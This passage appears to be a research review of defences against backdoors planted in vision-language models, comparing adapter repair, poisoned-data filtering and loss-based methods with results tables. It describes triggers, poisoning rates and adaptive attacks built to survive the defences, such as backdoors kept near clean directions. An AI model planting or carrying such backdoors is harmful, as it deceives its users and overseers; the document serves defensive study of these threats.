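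An adaptive attacker could also try to defeat the subtraction. *BadTV* (2026) presents a backdoor that survives when users add or subtract task vectors supplied by a third party. TBAR's defender makes the vector rather than downloading it, so the attack doesn't directly apply. A closer test would be a backdoor trained so that its direction overlaps with that of a useful capability, which would force the defender to choose between removing the backdoor and keeping the capability.

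## Experiments that repair the adapter of a captioning model

When an attacker has changed only a captioning model's adapter, putting the public adapter back always removes the backdoor. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, did this to Qwen3-VL-8B after four different attacks on COCO captioning. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to 0%, and the model regained all its original abilities, since nothing else in it had changed. But CIDEr fell from between 121 and 129 to 68.84, because the repair also discarded what the model had learned from the clean part of the training data.

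Two methods from 2026, OrthoPurify and PSR, try to reset only the part of the adapter that carries the backdoor. Both need the public weights and a few clean examples but, unlike TBAR, don't need a real or reconstructed trigger.

### OrthoPurify

Yang and colleagues designed OrthoPurify on the idea that poisoned fine-tuning changes an adapter mostly in the same ways as clean fine-tuning, plus a few ways of its own. To find these, the method applies singular value decomposition (SVD) to the weight update, ΔW, of each matrix in the adapter. SVD splits the update's effect on an input x into a ranked list of simpler effects:

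ΔW x = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

Each v is an input direction, each u is an output direction, and each σ is the strength of the effect, sorted from strongest to weakest. The more an image's features point along v₁, the more the update pushes the output along u₁.

The repair has four steps:

1. Subtract the public weights from the suspect ones to get ΔW, and collect its ten strongest input directions as the columns of a matrix V.
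2. Fine-tune the public adapter for eight steps on 64 clean examples, and collect the ten strongest input directions of that update as V_ref.
3. Compute the principal angles between the two sets with a second SVD: VᵀV_ref = P diag(cos θ₁, …, cos θ₁₀) Qᵀ.
4. Let D contain the columns of VP whose angle is above 50°, and remove them from the update:

W_repaired = W_suspect − ΔW D Dᵀ

Principal angles pair the directions in two sets. The first pair is the closest match between the sets, the second is the closest match at right angles to the first, and so on. A small angle means clean training also changed the adapter along that direction, while an angle near 90° means the direction is missing from the clean set. For any removed direction d, the formula gives W_repaired d = W_pretrained d, so the repaired matrix maps that part of its input exactly as the public adapter would.

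On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Yang and colleagues compared the five strongest directions of each backdoored update with those of a fully trained clean update. Under each of the six attacks, most angles between the two sets of directions were below 30° and one was above 70°. The strengths of the directions, σ, were almost the same as in clean training, so a defender who looked only at σ would have missed the backdoor.

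A real defender has no fully trained clean adapter, but the brief training in step 2 is enough because only the directions matter. Each training step adds an average gradient plus noise, and when averaged over T steps, the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. After two training steps, the flagged directions already had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those flagged using a fully trained clean adapter. The whole repair took 46 seconds on one graphics card.

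### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that a matrix has two inputs and two outputs, and that the defender compares only the single strongest direction of each update. The suspect update, written row by row, is

ΔW = [6, 8; 4, −3]

Its SVD has a strength of 10 along the input direction v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 5 along v₂ = (0.8, −0.6). The strongest direction of the clean reference is (1, 0). The cosine of the angle between (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) is 0.6, so the angle is 53°. This is above the threshold, so D is the column (0.6, 0.8), and

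ΔW D Dᵀ = [6, 8; 0, 0]

remaining update = [0, 0; 4, −3]

After the projection, an input of (0.6, 0.8), which the suspect update used to shift by (10, 0), gets no shift. An input along v₂ gets the same shift as before. An input along the clean reference's direction, (1, 0), used to get a shift of (6, 4) and now gets (0, 4). The projection removes this part of the useful change because the removed direction is at 53° to the clean one, and it would not have done so if the two were at 90°.

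### PSR

Liu and colleagues' method, PSR (Perturb-Select-Restore), works on output channels instead of input directions. A channel is one row of a weight matrix and its bias, which together produce one number in the layer's output.

PSR relies on a difference between backdoored and clean LLaVA-1.5 adapters, which the researchers call projection fragility. They searched for small changes to an adapter's weights that would most increase its loss on clean examples. As they allowed larger changes, the loss rose more for adapters backdoored with BadNet, Blended or TrojVLM than for a clean adapter.

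To find the fragile channels, PSR freezes the weights and multiplies each channel's output by θ(1 + δ). The score θ lies between 0 and 1, and the disturbance δ lies between −0.016 and 0.016. For 1,000 rounds, PSR alternates between choosing the δ values that most increase the loss on 256 clean examples and adjusting the scores to reduce

loss with δ + 0.5 × loss without δ + 0.006 × sum of the scores

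The last term pulls every score towards zero, while the clean loss keeps the scores high for channels that the model needs. Channels that do more harm when disturbed should end up with lower scores. PSR then resets the 30% of channels with the lowest scores in each layer to their public weights and biases.

### Results under six attacks

Both teams tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on COCO captions and VQAv2 questions, with the same six attack names and the same target phrase. OrthoPurify reduced the ASR to 0% in all 24 settings. The table gives the backdoored model's clean utility before and after the repair, as CIDEr for COCO and percentage accuracy for VQAv2.

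| Attack | LLaVA, COCO | Qwen3-VL, COCO | LLaVA, VQAv2 | Qwen3-VL, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 121.48 → 125.85 | 70.92 → 71.59 | 76.92 → 77.47 | 84.24 → 79.95 |
| Blended | 129.98 → 131.79 | 67.86 → 69.95 | 67.84 → 65.49 | 83.56 → 86.00 |
| WaNet | 121.48 → 126.20 | 68.04 → 69.79 | 76.14 → 79.69 | 84.86 → 84.57 |
| ISSBA | 126.74 → 125.12 | 66.01 → 64.94 | 66.41 → 66.80 | 83.07 → 84.77 |
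| TrojVLM | 107.66 → 130.08 | 79.20 → 74.06 | 75.42 → 76.69 | 83.72 → 81.25 |
| VLOOD | 117.36 → 121.84 | 24.97 → 25.03 | 70.18 → 61.39 | 85.29 → 84.57 |

Clean utility rose in 15 of the 24 settings. The largest loss was for VLOOD on LLaVA's VQAv2 model, which kept 87% of its accuracy.

PSR's results are below, with the remaining ASR in brackets. It was never above 1.70%.

| Attack | LLaVA, COCO | Qwen3-VL, COCO | LLaVA, VQAv2 | Qwen3-VL, VQAv2 |
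|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 120.70 → 120.55 (0.84) | 128.38 → 124.42 (0.90) | 74.84 → 72.85 (0.12) | 80.96 → 79.66 (0.62) |
| Blended | 124.17 → 120.67 (1.54) | 127.74 → 123.03 (1.70) | 74.07 → 75.11 (0.58) | 79.50 → 79.61 (0.00) |
| WaNet | 123.70 → 121.70 (0.56) | 121.71 → 126.09 (0.04) | 74.47 → 75.45 (0.08) | 80.43 → 80.00 (0.00) |
| ISSBA | 123.69 → 122.93 (0.00) | 128.13 → 126.00 (0.00) | 73.81 → 75.28 (0.12) | 80.25 → 80.10 (0.00) |
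| TrojVLM | 117.77 → 121.04 (1.60) | 126.05 → 125.37 (0.32) | 74.14 → 74.35 (0.14) | 80.74 → 79.73 (0.50) |
| VLOOD | 120.88 → 121.84 (0.28) | 127.73 → 127.30 (0.00) | 41.60 → 26.57 (1.40) | 49.00 → 53.66 (0.10) |

Clean utility changed by less than five points in all but one setting. With VLOOD on LLaVA's VQAv2 model, accuracy fell from 41.60% to 26.57%. VLOOD had already damaged this model before the repair, since the other five attacks left accuracy at about 74%. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen channels gave 24.91%, so the loss probably came from restoring 30% of this adapter rather than from PSR's choice of channels. A variant of an older method, Fine-Pruning, restored the same number of channels and then trained the rest on clean data. It kept 40.19% accuracy and left an ASR of 0.32%.

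The methods can't be compared directly across the two tables because each team trained its own backdoored models, which performed very differently even before the repair. On COCO, Yang and colleagues' Qwen3-VL models mostly had CIDEr scores between 66 and 79, while Liu and colleagues' scored at least 121. Yang and colleagues attribute their low scores to Qwen3-VL writing longer captions than COCO's human ones, but Liu and colleagues used the same prompt and their models learned the short style.

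OrthoPurify's COCO results on Qwen3-VL are weak evidence that it preserves fine-tuned skills, because fine-tuning apparently taught Yang and colleagues' model very little that CIDEr measures. Their cleanly fine-tuned Qwen3-VL scored 67.61, while Liu and colleagues reported 68.84 for the public adapter. A defender could probably have restored the whole public adapter, without SVD, and scored about the same.

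PSR could have lost more captioning performance in that setting. For each of the four attacks with a full-restoration result, it kept at least 92% of the CIDEr points that fine-tuning had added to the public adapter's score. *BackdoorVLM*'s results for Qwen2.5-VL suggest that much of this retained gain may come from matching COCO's caption style.

### Do the chosen directions matter?

Yang and colleagues ran a good control for OrthoPurify. For each attack on LLaVA's COCO model, they removed the same number of directions as OrthoPurify, between three and seven, but either drew them at random from the ten strongest or took the ones closest to the clean reference. Each cell gives the remaining ASR in percent, then CIDEr. The random column is an average over five draws.

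| Attack | Angle above 50° | Random | Closest to the clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0 / 125.85 | 70.7 / 124.29 | 83.79 / 112.67 |
| Blended | 0 / 131.79 | 58.5 / 124.28 | 72.07 / 115.48 |
| WaNet | 0 / 126.20 | 60.2 / 121.83 | 0 / 110.34 |
| ISSBA | 0 / 125.12 | 36.9 / 125.78 | 0 / 115.64 |
| TrojVLM | 0 / 130.08 | 60.0 / 111.15 | 93.36 / 121.79 |
| VLOOD | 0 / 121.84 | 42.7 / 122.83 | 4.49 / 113.49 |

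Only repairs using the flagged directions removed the backdoor every time. With randomly drawn directions, the attack success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, presumably depending on whether the draw included the right direction. The flagged directions accounted for only 3% to 15% of the update's squared size.

The last column shows that removing the directions shared with clean training also eliminated the WaNet and ISSBA backdoors, but lowered CIDEr by more than ten points. This is harder to explain if the backdoor occupies only a few directions of its own. When Yang and colleagues instead kept only the flagged directions and discarded the rest of the update, the ASR was also low. The backdoor seems to depend on both the flagged directions and some of the ordinary ones. A defender can break it by removing either, but removing the flagged ones harms captioning much less.

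Another study of the same LLaVA adapter partly supports this. *ProjLens* (2026) planted four backdoors with more varied goals, including refusals and descriptions of a different image. The weight updates looked unremarkable, with their strength spread over many directions. Yet removing the two strongest components from the second layer's update raised accuracy under the refusal backdoor from 6.01% to 70.49%. Removing up to five components did not help with a backdoor that appended a sentence to normal captions.

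However, the strongest components aren't always the right ones to remove. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, removed the single strongest component from each layer's update. This eliminated BadNet but left TrojVLM with an ASR of 90.49%. OrthoPurify compares against a clean reference, which removes the need to guess where the backdoor ranks among the components.

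### Do the chosen channels matter?

PSR's advantage over restoring random channels depends on the model. On LLaVA's COCO model, restoring a random 30% of channels cut BadNet's ASR from 99.38% to 0.66%, slightly lower than PSR's 0.84%. Random restoration also nearly removed Blended and TrojVLM, but it left ASRs of 17% to 34% for the other three attacks. On Qwen3-VL, it left ASRs of 53.52% for BadNet and 67.82% for TrojVLM, while PSR brought both below 1%.

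Choosing channels at random kept more clean utility than PSR did, with a higher CIDEr under all six attacks on both models, usually by one to four points. The channels PSR selects by score therefore seem to matter more than average to normal captioning as well as to the backdoor.

*ProjLens* offers a possible reason why restoring random channels works. It looked for hidden neurons in the adapter that responded specially to triggered images under the refusal backdoor and found none, because neurons fired about as often and as strongly on triggered images as on clean ones. If a backdoor is spread thinly over many channels, restoring any large share of them could break it. PSR would then be finding the channels whose restoration disrupts the backdoor most, and a separate set of backdoor channels may not exist.

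The backdoor in Qwen3-VL is also spread across layers. When Liu and colleagues restored channels only in the first layer of each of the adapter's modules, the ASR stayed between 83% and 98%. Restoring channels only in the second layers left it between 31% and 67%. It fell below 2% only when they restored channels in both layers.

Restoring the channels preserved captioning quality much better than setting them to zero. With the same channels zeroed, the ASR was 0% under all four attacks tested, but CIDEr was 97 to 118, compared with 123 to 126 after restoration. Zeroing a channel removes what the public adapter had learned along with what the attacker added.

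### Models without a backdoor

Yang and colleagues recommend OrthoPurify as a routine precaution, so its effect on clean models is important. They ran it on four models that they had fine-tuned without any poison:

| Clean model | CIDEr on COCO, before → after | Accuracy on VQAv2 (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 125.23 → 133.07 | 71.03 → 66.93 |
| Qwen3-VL | 67.61 → 70.07 | 84.24 → 85.87 |

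OrthoPurify flagged and removed some directions in all four clean models, so a defender can't infer from finding such directions that a model had a backdoor. LLaVA lost 4.1 points on VQAv2, or 6% of its accuracy. Yang and colleagues call the degradation on clean models negligible, which is fair for the other three but not for LLaVA.

OrthoPurify raised the CIDEr score of a clean LLaVA on COCO by almost eight points, more than it raised the score of the BadNet model. A backdoored model's gain is therefore not necessarily a repair of damage from the attack. The removed directions may include quirks of the training set, or they may have pulled the captions away from COCO's usual style. The repaired BadNet model scores higher than it did before the repair, but about seven points lower than the clean model after the same procedure (125.85 and 133.07).

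Liu and colleagues report no such test for PSR. PSR restores a fixed 30% of channels, so it would change as many channels in a clean adapter as in a backdoored one.

### When the clean examples come from elsewhere

OrthoPurify removes directions that clean training doesn't share, and the clean training data are the defender's choice. Yang and colleagues tested what happens when these data don't match the task that the suspect model learned. They kept the backdoored COCO models fixed and trained the reference adapter on other data:

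| Data for the clean reference | BadNet: CIDEr after repair | TrojVLM: CIDEr after repair |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 125.85 | 130.08 |
| Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs | 111.80 | 122.37 |
| COCO with captions cut to about four words | 112.03 | 121.21 |
| VQAv2 questions | 119.29 | 108.63 |

The ASR was 0% every time, but CIDEr was 7 to 21 points lower than with a matching reference. The loss makes sense because the reference update doesn't reflect skills that the reference data never require, so OrthoPurify cannot distinguish those skills from a backdoor.

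The main risk to capability in practice is probably that the repair erases skills the defender's clean data doesn't cover. Suppose a company fine-tunes an adapter on captions, charts and scanned forms, but the defender has only 64 clean captions. The directions the model learned for charts and forms could then exceed 50° and return to their public values. Neither team tested an adapter that had learned several tasks, and both scored each repaired model only on the dataset used in the attack. Skills the public adapter already had are at less risk, because both methods move the weights back towards it.

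PSR also needs clean examples from the target task, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, but they report no test with mismatched ones.

### Backdoors outside the adapter

Yang and colleagues also applied OrthoPurify to models in which the attacker had trained more than the adapter. When all 7 billion of LLaVA's parameters had been fine-tuned on poisoned COCO data, OrthoPurify removed BadNet and TrojVLM completely, and CIDEr rose slightly. Against BadVision, which changes only the image encoder, it reduced the ASR from 96.88% to 6.84%. Even on clean images, the target output appeared 2.73% of the time, so only a little of the backdoor may have remained. The largest drop in CIDEr in these tests was about two points, for TrojVLM planted by training the image encoder and the adapter together. CIDEr fell further on the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, from 62.57 to 55.01, when OrthoPurify removed a BadNet backdoor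 from the adapter alone.

The same procedure worked on a CLIP classifier. On ImageNet, it cut the ASR of a ViT-L/14 with a BadNet backdoor from 95.29% to 0%, while accuracy went from 70.70% to 70.90%. The result is promising but covers only one attack. Nobody seems to have tried OrthoPurify against BadCLIP, which survived most of the retraining methods.

Liu and colleagues tested PSR only on backdoors in the adapter.

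### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker can train the backdoor to stay close to the directions that clean training uses. In five of the seven versions of this attack, the backdoor still worked on more than 91% of triggered images after OrthoPurify repaired the model at its default threshold of 50°. In the other two, the attacker's constraint was so tight that the backdoor failed even without the repair.

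Lowering the threshold to 30° still left an ASR of up to 25%, while at 20° the ASR was 0% in every version. But a defender can't measure the real ASR, and clean utility looked normal even after the failed repairs at 50°. Yang and colleagues advise using the lowest threshold that preserves clean utility. In their test, the 20° threshold lowered CIDEr by up to 8.5 points compared with no defence, though in one version CIDEr rose by more than five points.

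A second attacker tried to push the backdoor out of the ten strongest directions. This mostly failed, and the highest remaining ASR was 7.6%.

At its standard settings, PSR did better against the adaptive attacks aimed at it. Liu and colleagues tested three on Qwen3-VL, the strongest of which simulated the entire repair while planting the backdoor. After repair, the highest ASR was 2.94%, and CIDEr stayed between 124 and 128. Each team designed the attacks on its own method, so an outsider might find a stronger one.

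### The disagreement over clean fine-tuning

Both teams compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, but their results for this baseline differ sharply. Zhang and colleagues tested the same baseline against the same six attacks and got a third set of results. The table shows the ASR (%) that remained after LLaVA-1.5-7B was fine-tuned on clean COCO data.

| Attack | Yang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
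|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 98.44 | 99.36 | 0.00 |
| Blended | 93.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WaNet | 96.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ISSBA | 83.59 | 1.82 | 0.00 |
| TrojVLM | 96.09 | 93.46 | 4.17 |
| VLOOD | 28.32 | 98.68 | 0.26 |

Rivalry between groups can't explain this, since Zhifang Zhang and Lei Feng are authors of all three papers.

The defender's main settings don't explain it either. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples for two epochs with the AdamW optimiser and a learning rate of 0.0002. Zhang and colleagues used the same four settings and removed nearly everything. Liu and colleagues say only that they fine-tuned for two epochs on clean data. Their run changed the models' CIDEr by less than half a point for every attack, while Yang and colleagues' run raised it by 7 to 21 points. A lower learning rate or fewer examples could explain the smaller change, but not how such light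 fine-tuning erased two backdoors completely and a third almost completely.

The type of trigger accounts for some of the pattern. In Liu and colleagues' results, the three attacks that survived all use a small patch, and the three that vanished or nearly vanished alter the whole image. Their Qwen3-VL results on COCO show the same split, as do Yang and colleagues' results for that model, though less clearly. Clean fine-tuning of CLIP also removed Blended and WaNet more thoroughly than BadNet. Perhaps a faint overlay or warp acts through features that also occur in ordinary photographs, so training on photographs overwrites the backdoor, while a patch of noise produces features that clean images lack. In Yang and colleagues' LLaVA results, however, the whole-image triggers survived and a patch attack, VLOOD, weakened most.

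The most likely remaining cause is that the teams planted the backdoors differently. Yang and colleagues usually hid 300 poisoned examples among 3,000, while Zhang and colleagues hid 300 among 6,000, so Yang and colleagues' model was trained on about half as many clean captions while it learned the backdoor. The teams also implemented attacks with the same names differently. Zhang and colleagues placed BadNet's patch at random positions, made the Blended picture twice as strong, and trained TrojVLM and VLOOD without those attacks' special loss terms.

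Zhang and colleagues also measured the ASR with FastV, which speeds up the model by discarding most of the visual tokens. FastV is unlikely to explain their low ASR figures, because the undefended backdoors still worked on at least 99% of triggered images with it switched on.

Clean fine-tuning sometimes wrecked the model instead. On VQAv2, it lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 83.56% to 8.66% under the Blended attack in Yang and colleagues' experiments, and from 80.43% to 0.20% under the WaNet attack in Liu and colleagues'. Answering "yes" to every question would score far higher than 0.20%, so the WaNet model had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. A lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse, but neither team reports trying one.

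Backdoors also persisted in *MTAttack* (2025), which plants several triggers with different targets in one model. In Qwen2.5-VL, they kept an attack success rate above 80% after fine-tuning on twice as much clean data as the attacker had used. The attack optimises its triggers, so they should be harder to remove than a patch of noise.

If Zhang and colleagues' figures are typical, a defender with 1,000 clean examples has little need for OrthoPurify or PSR against these six attacks. The advantage of those methods would be that they work with only 64 or 256 examples. But clean fine-tuning is nearly useless on LLaVA if Yang and colleagues' figures are typical. Running one fine-tuning script on all three teams' backdoored models would show whether the difference comes from the attacks or the repair.

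## Experiments that fine-tune on poisoned data without learning the backdoor

A company that does its own fine-tuning can act before the model learns a backdoor. Fine-tuning services, for example, train models on examples uploaded by customers, some of which may be poisoned.

The service could delete suspicious examples, replace their answers, or change the training loss so that the model doesn't connect the trigger with the attacker's answer. Comparing each defence with ordinary fine-tuning on the same poisoned data shows how much general capability is lost. All these defences assume that poisoned examples affect the model differently from clean ones.

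### Filtering by attention

When a captioning model writes a token, its attention weights set how much it draws on each earlier token, including the visual tokens. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, found that in some layers of a backdoored LLaVA, a trigger patch attracts most of the attention that the model gives to the image. Their filter, Believe Your Eyes (BYE), detects this with entropy, a measure of how widely the attention is spread:

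H = −Σₜ aₜ log aₜ

Here aₜ is the share of the attention on the image that goes to visual token t. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual tokens, so even attention has an entropy of log 576 = 6.36. A small patch in the middle of a square image overlaps four of those tokens. If all the attention were split evenly among those four, the entropy would be log 4 = 1.39.

BYE works in five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on all the data, including any poison.
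2. Run the model on every training example. For each layer, average the attention from the first token of the answer to the image over the layer's attention heads, and compute the entropy.
3. Fit two bell curves to each layer's entropies, and keep the layers where the curves are far apart. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the condition is |μ₁ − μ₂| ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²) ≥ 2.
4. Average each example's entropy over those layers, fit two bell curves again, and delete the examples in the low-entropy group.
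5. Fine-tune again on the remaining examples.

Rong and colleagues tested BYE on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, another open captioning model. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The datasets were ScienceQA (school science questions), IconQA (questions about abstract diagrams), RSVQA (questions about satellite images) and Flickr30k (captions). In 10% of the training examples, they put a black square in the centre of the image and replaced the answer with "Backdoor Attack!".

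The table's middle columns show clean utility followed by attack success rate (ASR). Clean utility is CIDEr for Flickr30k and percentage accuracy for the other datasets. The share of clean examples lost is calculated from the reported precision and recall and the size of each training set.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | BYE | Poisoned examples caught (%) | Clean examples lost (%) |
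|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 91.72 / 97.32 | 89.64 / 0.05 | 94.7 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 80.51 / 87.85 | 83.39 / 0.00 | 86.4 | 0.01 |
| LLaVA, RSVQA | 72.01 / 99.90 | 72.81 / 0.00 | 99.4 | 0.02 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 71.03 / 82.80 | 70.62 / 1.40 | 80.3 | 0.4 |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 91.47 / 97.12 | 92.07 / 8.97 | 97.9 | 0.9 |
| InternVL, IconQA | 89.96 / 92.13 | 89.98 / 6.87 | 91.0 | 0.1 |
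| InternVL, RSVQA | 65.21 / 99.76 | 66.09 / 7.18 | 99.8 | 0.1 |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 48.55 / 76.60 | 47.17 / 12.40 | 82.0 | 0.4 |

BYE nearly eliminated the backdoor in LLaVA and greatly weakened it in InternVL. Clean utility changed by less than three points in every case.

The number of poisoned examples that BYE missed doesn't explain the remaining ASR, though. It missed 136 of 1,000 on IconQA with LLaVA, where the ASR was zero, but only two on RSVQA with InternVL, where the ASR was 7.18%. Two examples among roughly 9,000 are unlikely to have planted a backdoor, so InternVL's remaining ASR may come from some other part of the procedure. The 136 examples were about 1.5% of the remaining IconQA data, and in *BackdoorVLM* a poison rate of about 1% was enough for a refusal backdoor that nearly always worked. Perhaps BYE missed mainly the diagrams in which a black square hardly stands out,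 and the model couldn't learn the trigger from them for the same reason.

### What wrongly discarded data costs

The ScienceQA training set has 6,218 examples, 621 of them poisoned. With LLaVA, BYE deleted 588 of the poisoned examples and 7 clean ones. Accuracy was 2.1 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, but losing seven clean examples can't be the reason. Deleting a random 20% of the data, or over 1,200 examples, lowered accuracy by about the same amount. The difference may be mostly chance variation between training runs, but the results table doesn't include the spread across runs, which would settle it.

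BYE made more mistakes with other triggers. When the patch was a checkerboard, it deleted about 148 (2.6%) of the clean examples, and accuracy was 87.95%. It deleted about as many clean examples when the attacker spread several patches over each image to disperse the attention, and the attack success rate was then 1.16%. BYE also depends heavily on selecting which layers to use. Without that selection, it would have deleted 637 clean examples along with 591 poisoned ones.

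The random deletions show that losing a few percent of the clean data at random would do little harm, but a filter's mistakes aren't random. Suppose a company uploads 9,400 photographs, 500 scanned forms and, unknowingly, 100 poisoned images. To answer a question about a form, the model has to focus on one small field, so its attention has low entropy even when the form is clean. If the filter deletes 95 poisoned images, 20 photographs and 400 forms, the company loses only 4.2% of its clean examples (420 of 9,900) but 80% of its forms.

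The usual test would hardly show the damage. Forms make up about 5% of the clean data, so if accuracy on forms fell from 80% to 50%, overall accuracy would fall by only 1.5 points. Two of the eight changes in clean utility in the BYE table were larger.

Rong and colleagues' experiments can't detect this kind of loss because each dataset contains one broad type of task. With LLaVA, the filter deleted only two of the 9,000 clean satellite images in RSVQA, which shows that a dataset is safe from the filter when all of it is specialised. The harder case is a small group of unusual examples in a larger, ordinary dataset.

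They also report no run on unpoisoned data, which is presumably what most customers upload. BYE has some protection here, because it has no basis for deleting anything if no layer's two curves are far enough apart. But two natural groups, such as forms and photographs, could produce the same separation as poisoned and clean images.

### Triggers that don't concentrate attention

The BYE experiments used only patch triggers. Blended and WaNet triggers alter the whole image, so the model may need to spread its attention widely to recognise them. Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) use the entropy formula to make this argument in *TCAP*. If attention is confined to the tokens a trigger covers, its entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of those tokens. That limit is far below normal for a patch, but for a trigger that covers all 576 tokens it is the highest entropy possible. They conclude that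 BYE is ineffective against whole-image triggers, and report that it also performs worse on newer models.

Liu, Fang and Cong propose TCAP as an alternative filter. It measures how each head's attention is split among the system instructions, the image and the user's text, then looks for heads where a small group of examples has an unusual split. This could also reveal a trigger in the text. They also note that when poison is rare, the poisoned examples may be too few to form a clear second peak, so TCAP fits between one and five bell curves per head, whereas BYE always fits two.

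A 10% poison rate makes BYE's task easier than it might be in practice. An attacker who poisons 0.5% of a 10,000-example dataset adds 50 examples, which the curve-fitting could easily treat as the edge of the normal group.

### Replacing implausible answers

Filtering out a poisoned example also removes its image, which is otherwise usable. *BYORn* (Bootstrap Your Own Responses; Sabolić, Oršić and colleagues, 2026) keeps the image and changes the answer.

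BYORn identifies suspect answers by the probability that the pretrained model assigns to them. Given a photograph of a dog and a request for a caption, for example, a pretrained model assigns a very low probability to "Backdoor Attack!". During training, BYORn replaces answers that are improbable given the image and instruction with answers that the model generates itself. This pairs the trigger with an ordinary caption, so the model learns to ignore the trigger.

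*BYORn* also gives this procedure a mathematical justification. Fine-tuning aims for a low average loss over the clean data distribution, but the defender can't measure this loss because the sample is contaminated. BYORn follows the gradient of an estimated upper bound on it. To the extent that the estimate is accurate, a low bound would guarantee good performance on clean data of the same kind, but not on other tasks.

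Sabolić and colleagues report that BYORn offers a better trade-off between ASR and clean performance than earlier defences, and that it withstands adaptive attacks. The benchmark site Wizwand lists BYORn's CIDEr scores as 90.9 on COCO and 62 on Flickr30k, and its accuracy on ScienceQA as 88.9%. Wizwand doesn't list ASRs or matching scores for ordinary fine-tuning, so it's unclear from these figures how much performance BYORn retains.

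A false alarm in BYE removes one useful example from the training data, whereas a false alarm in BYORn trains the model on its old answer instead of the new one. The risk is greatest for the facts that a customer most wants to teach, such as the names of a company's own products, because those are the least plausible under the pretrained model. However, training a model partly on its own answers keeps it closer to its earlier behaviour, which might reduce forgetting.

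### Changing the training loss

The team behind CleanerCLIP took another approach and left both the examples and the answers in place. RobustIT, which Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, introduced, freezes the image encoder and most of the language model. It trains the adapter and the word-embedding layers with an extra term:

RobustIT loss = usual loss + α × (change in image features + change in text features)

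Each change is the squared distance between the features of an input and those of a distorted copy. The distortions are altered colours and mirror flips for images, and dropped words and synonyms for text. Xun and colleagues observe that backdoors often stop working when the trigger moves or changes colour, while the picture keeps its meaning. A second mechanism suppresses any adapter channel whose response is abnormally strong during training.

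RobustIT was tested on Otter-MPT-1B, a small captioning model, against seven attacks on Flickr30k and COCO, assuming that up to 5% of the data was poisoned. The reported results were attack success rates near zero, caption scores that held steady or improved, and less than 15% training overhead.

The extra term should share a weakness with CleanCLIP, which Singh and colleagues found worked much less well on triggers that didn't resemble its distortions. A black square in the centre of an image looks the same after a mirror flip and nearly the same after a change of colour, so the term would do little to disrupt it, and RobustIT would have to rely on suppressing channels.

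The term could also weaken abilities that caption scores barely measure. It penalises the adapter for representing a picture and its mirror image differently, but a model needs that difference to tell left from right or to read text. The same penalty for pictures whose colours have been changed could make the model worse at naming colours. The reported metrics, BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE, compare the model's captions with ones people wrote, and people rarely mention which side of a photograph something is on.

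*Semantic Shield* (2024) applied an earlier version of the idea to CLIP. During training, the attention that CLIP gives to each region of an image has to match how well the region fits knowledge about the caption drawn from a language model. A patch unrelated to the caption should then have little influence on what the model learns.

### A defence that costs performance on clean data

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, also train on distorted copies, but with a very different loss. For each image, they make a copy in which a random patch covering 1% to 5% of the area is masked, shuffled or replaced by noise. Then they minimise

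usual loss + λ₁ × feature difference + λ₂ × output similarity + λ₃ × overconfidence

The feature term pulls the model's internal representations of the two versions together. The output term pushes apart the model's next-token probabilities for the two versions. Fang and colleagues include it because a backdoored model gives the attacker's answer to both versions with almost identical confidence. The last term penalises output distributions whose entropy falls below a set minimum.

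They poisoned 5% of the LADD instruction dataset, fine-tuned three models on it and tested them on COCO and Flickr30k. An attack counted as successful if the output contained the word "banana". The table shows CIDEr, then attack success rate (ASR), for OpenFlamingo on COCO. The low-frequency attack hides its trigger in gradual brightness changes across an image, the input-aware attack generates a new trigger for each image, and DualKey needs two triggers at once.

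| Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fang and colleagues' defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 / 0.3 | 89.4 / 0.8 |
| BadNet | 1.5 / 98.9 | 45.5 / 48.7 |
| Blended | 1.9 / 98.5 | 41.3 / 58.6 |
| Low-frequency | 78.9 / 98.9 | 83.1 / 38.7 |
| WaNet | 74.2 / 96.7 | 78.0 / 45.8 |
| Input-aware | 80.4 / 98.1 | 84.6 / 27.1 |
| DualKey | 79.6 / 98.9 | 83.7 / 30.7 |

Every backdoor still worked on more than a quarter of triggered images. The other two models, Otter and BLIP-2, had attack success rates (ASRs) between 31% and 60%. Models with ASRs this high are hardly safe to use in a service, but the defence did better than the three alternatives that Fang and colleagues tried against BadNet on Flickr30k. Fine-Pruning, the best of the three, left an ASR of 71.3%, compared with 53.0% for their own method.

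The row without an attack is the most useful for measuring capability. With clean training data, the defence lowered CIDEr from 98.9 to 89.4, or 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. A customer who uploaded clean data would get worse captions with no benefit. The output term is a likely cause. It rewards outputs that change when a patch covering 1% of the picture is missing, but a good caption shouldn't change, so the term works against normal captioning as well as against the backdoor.

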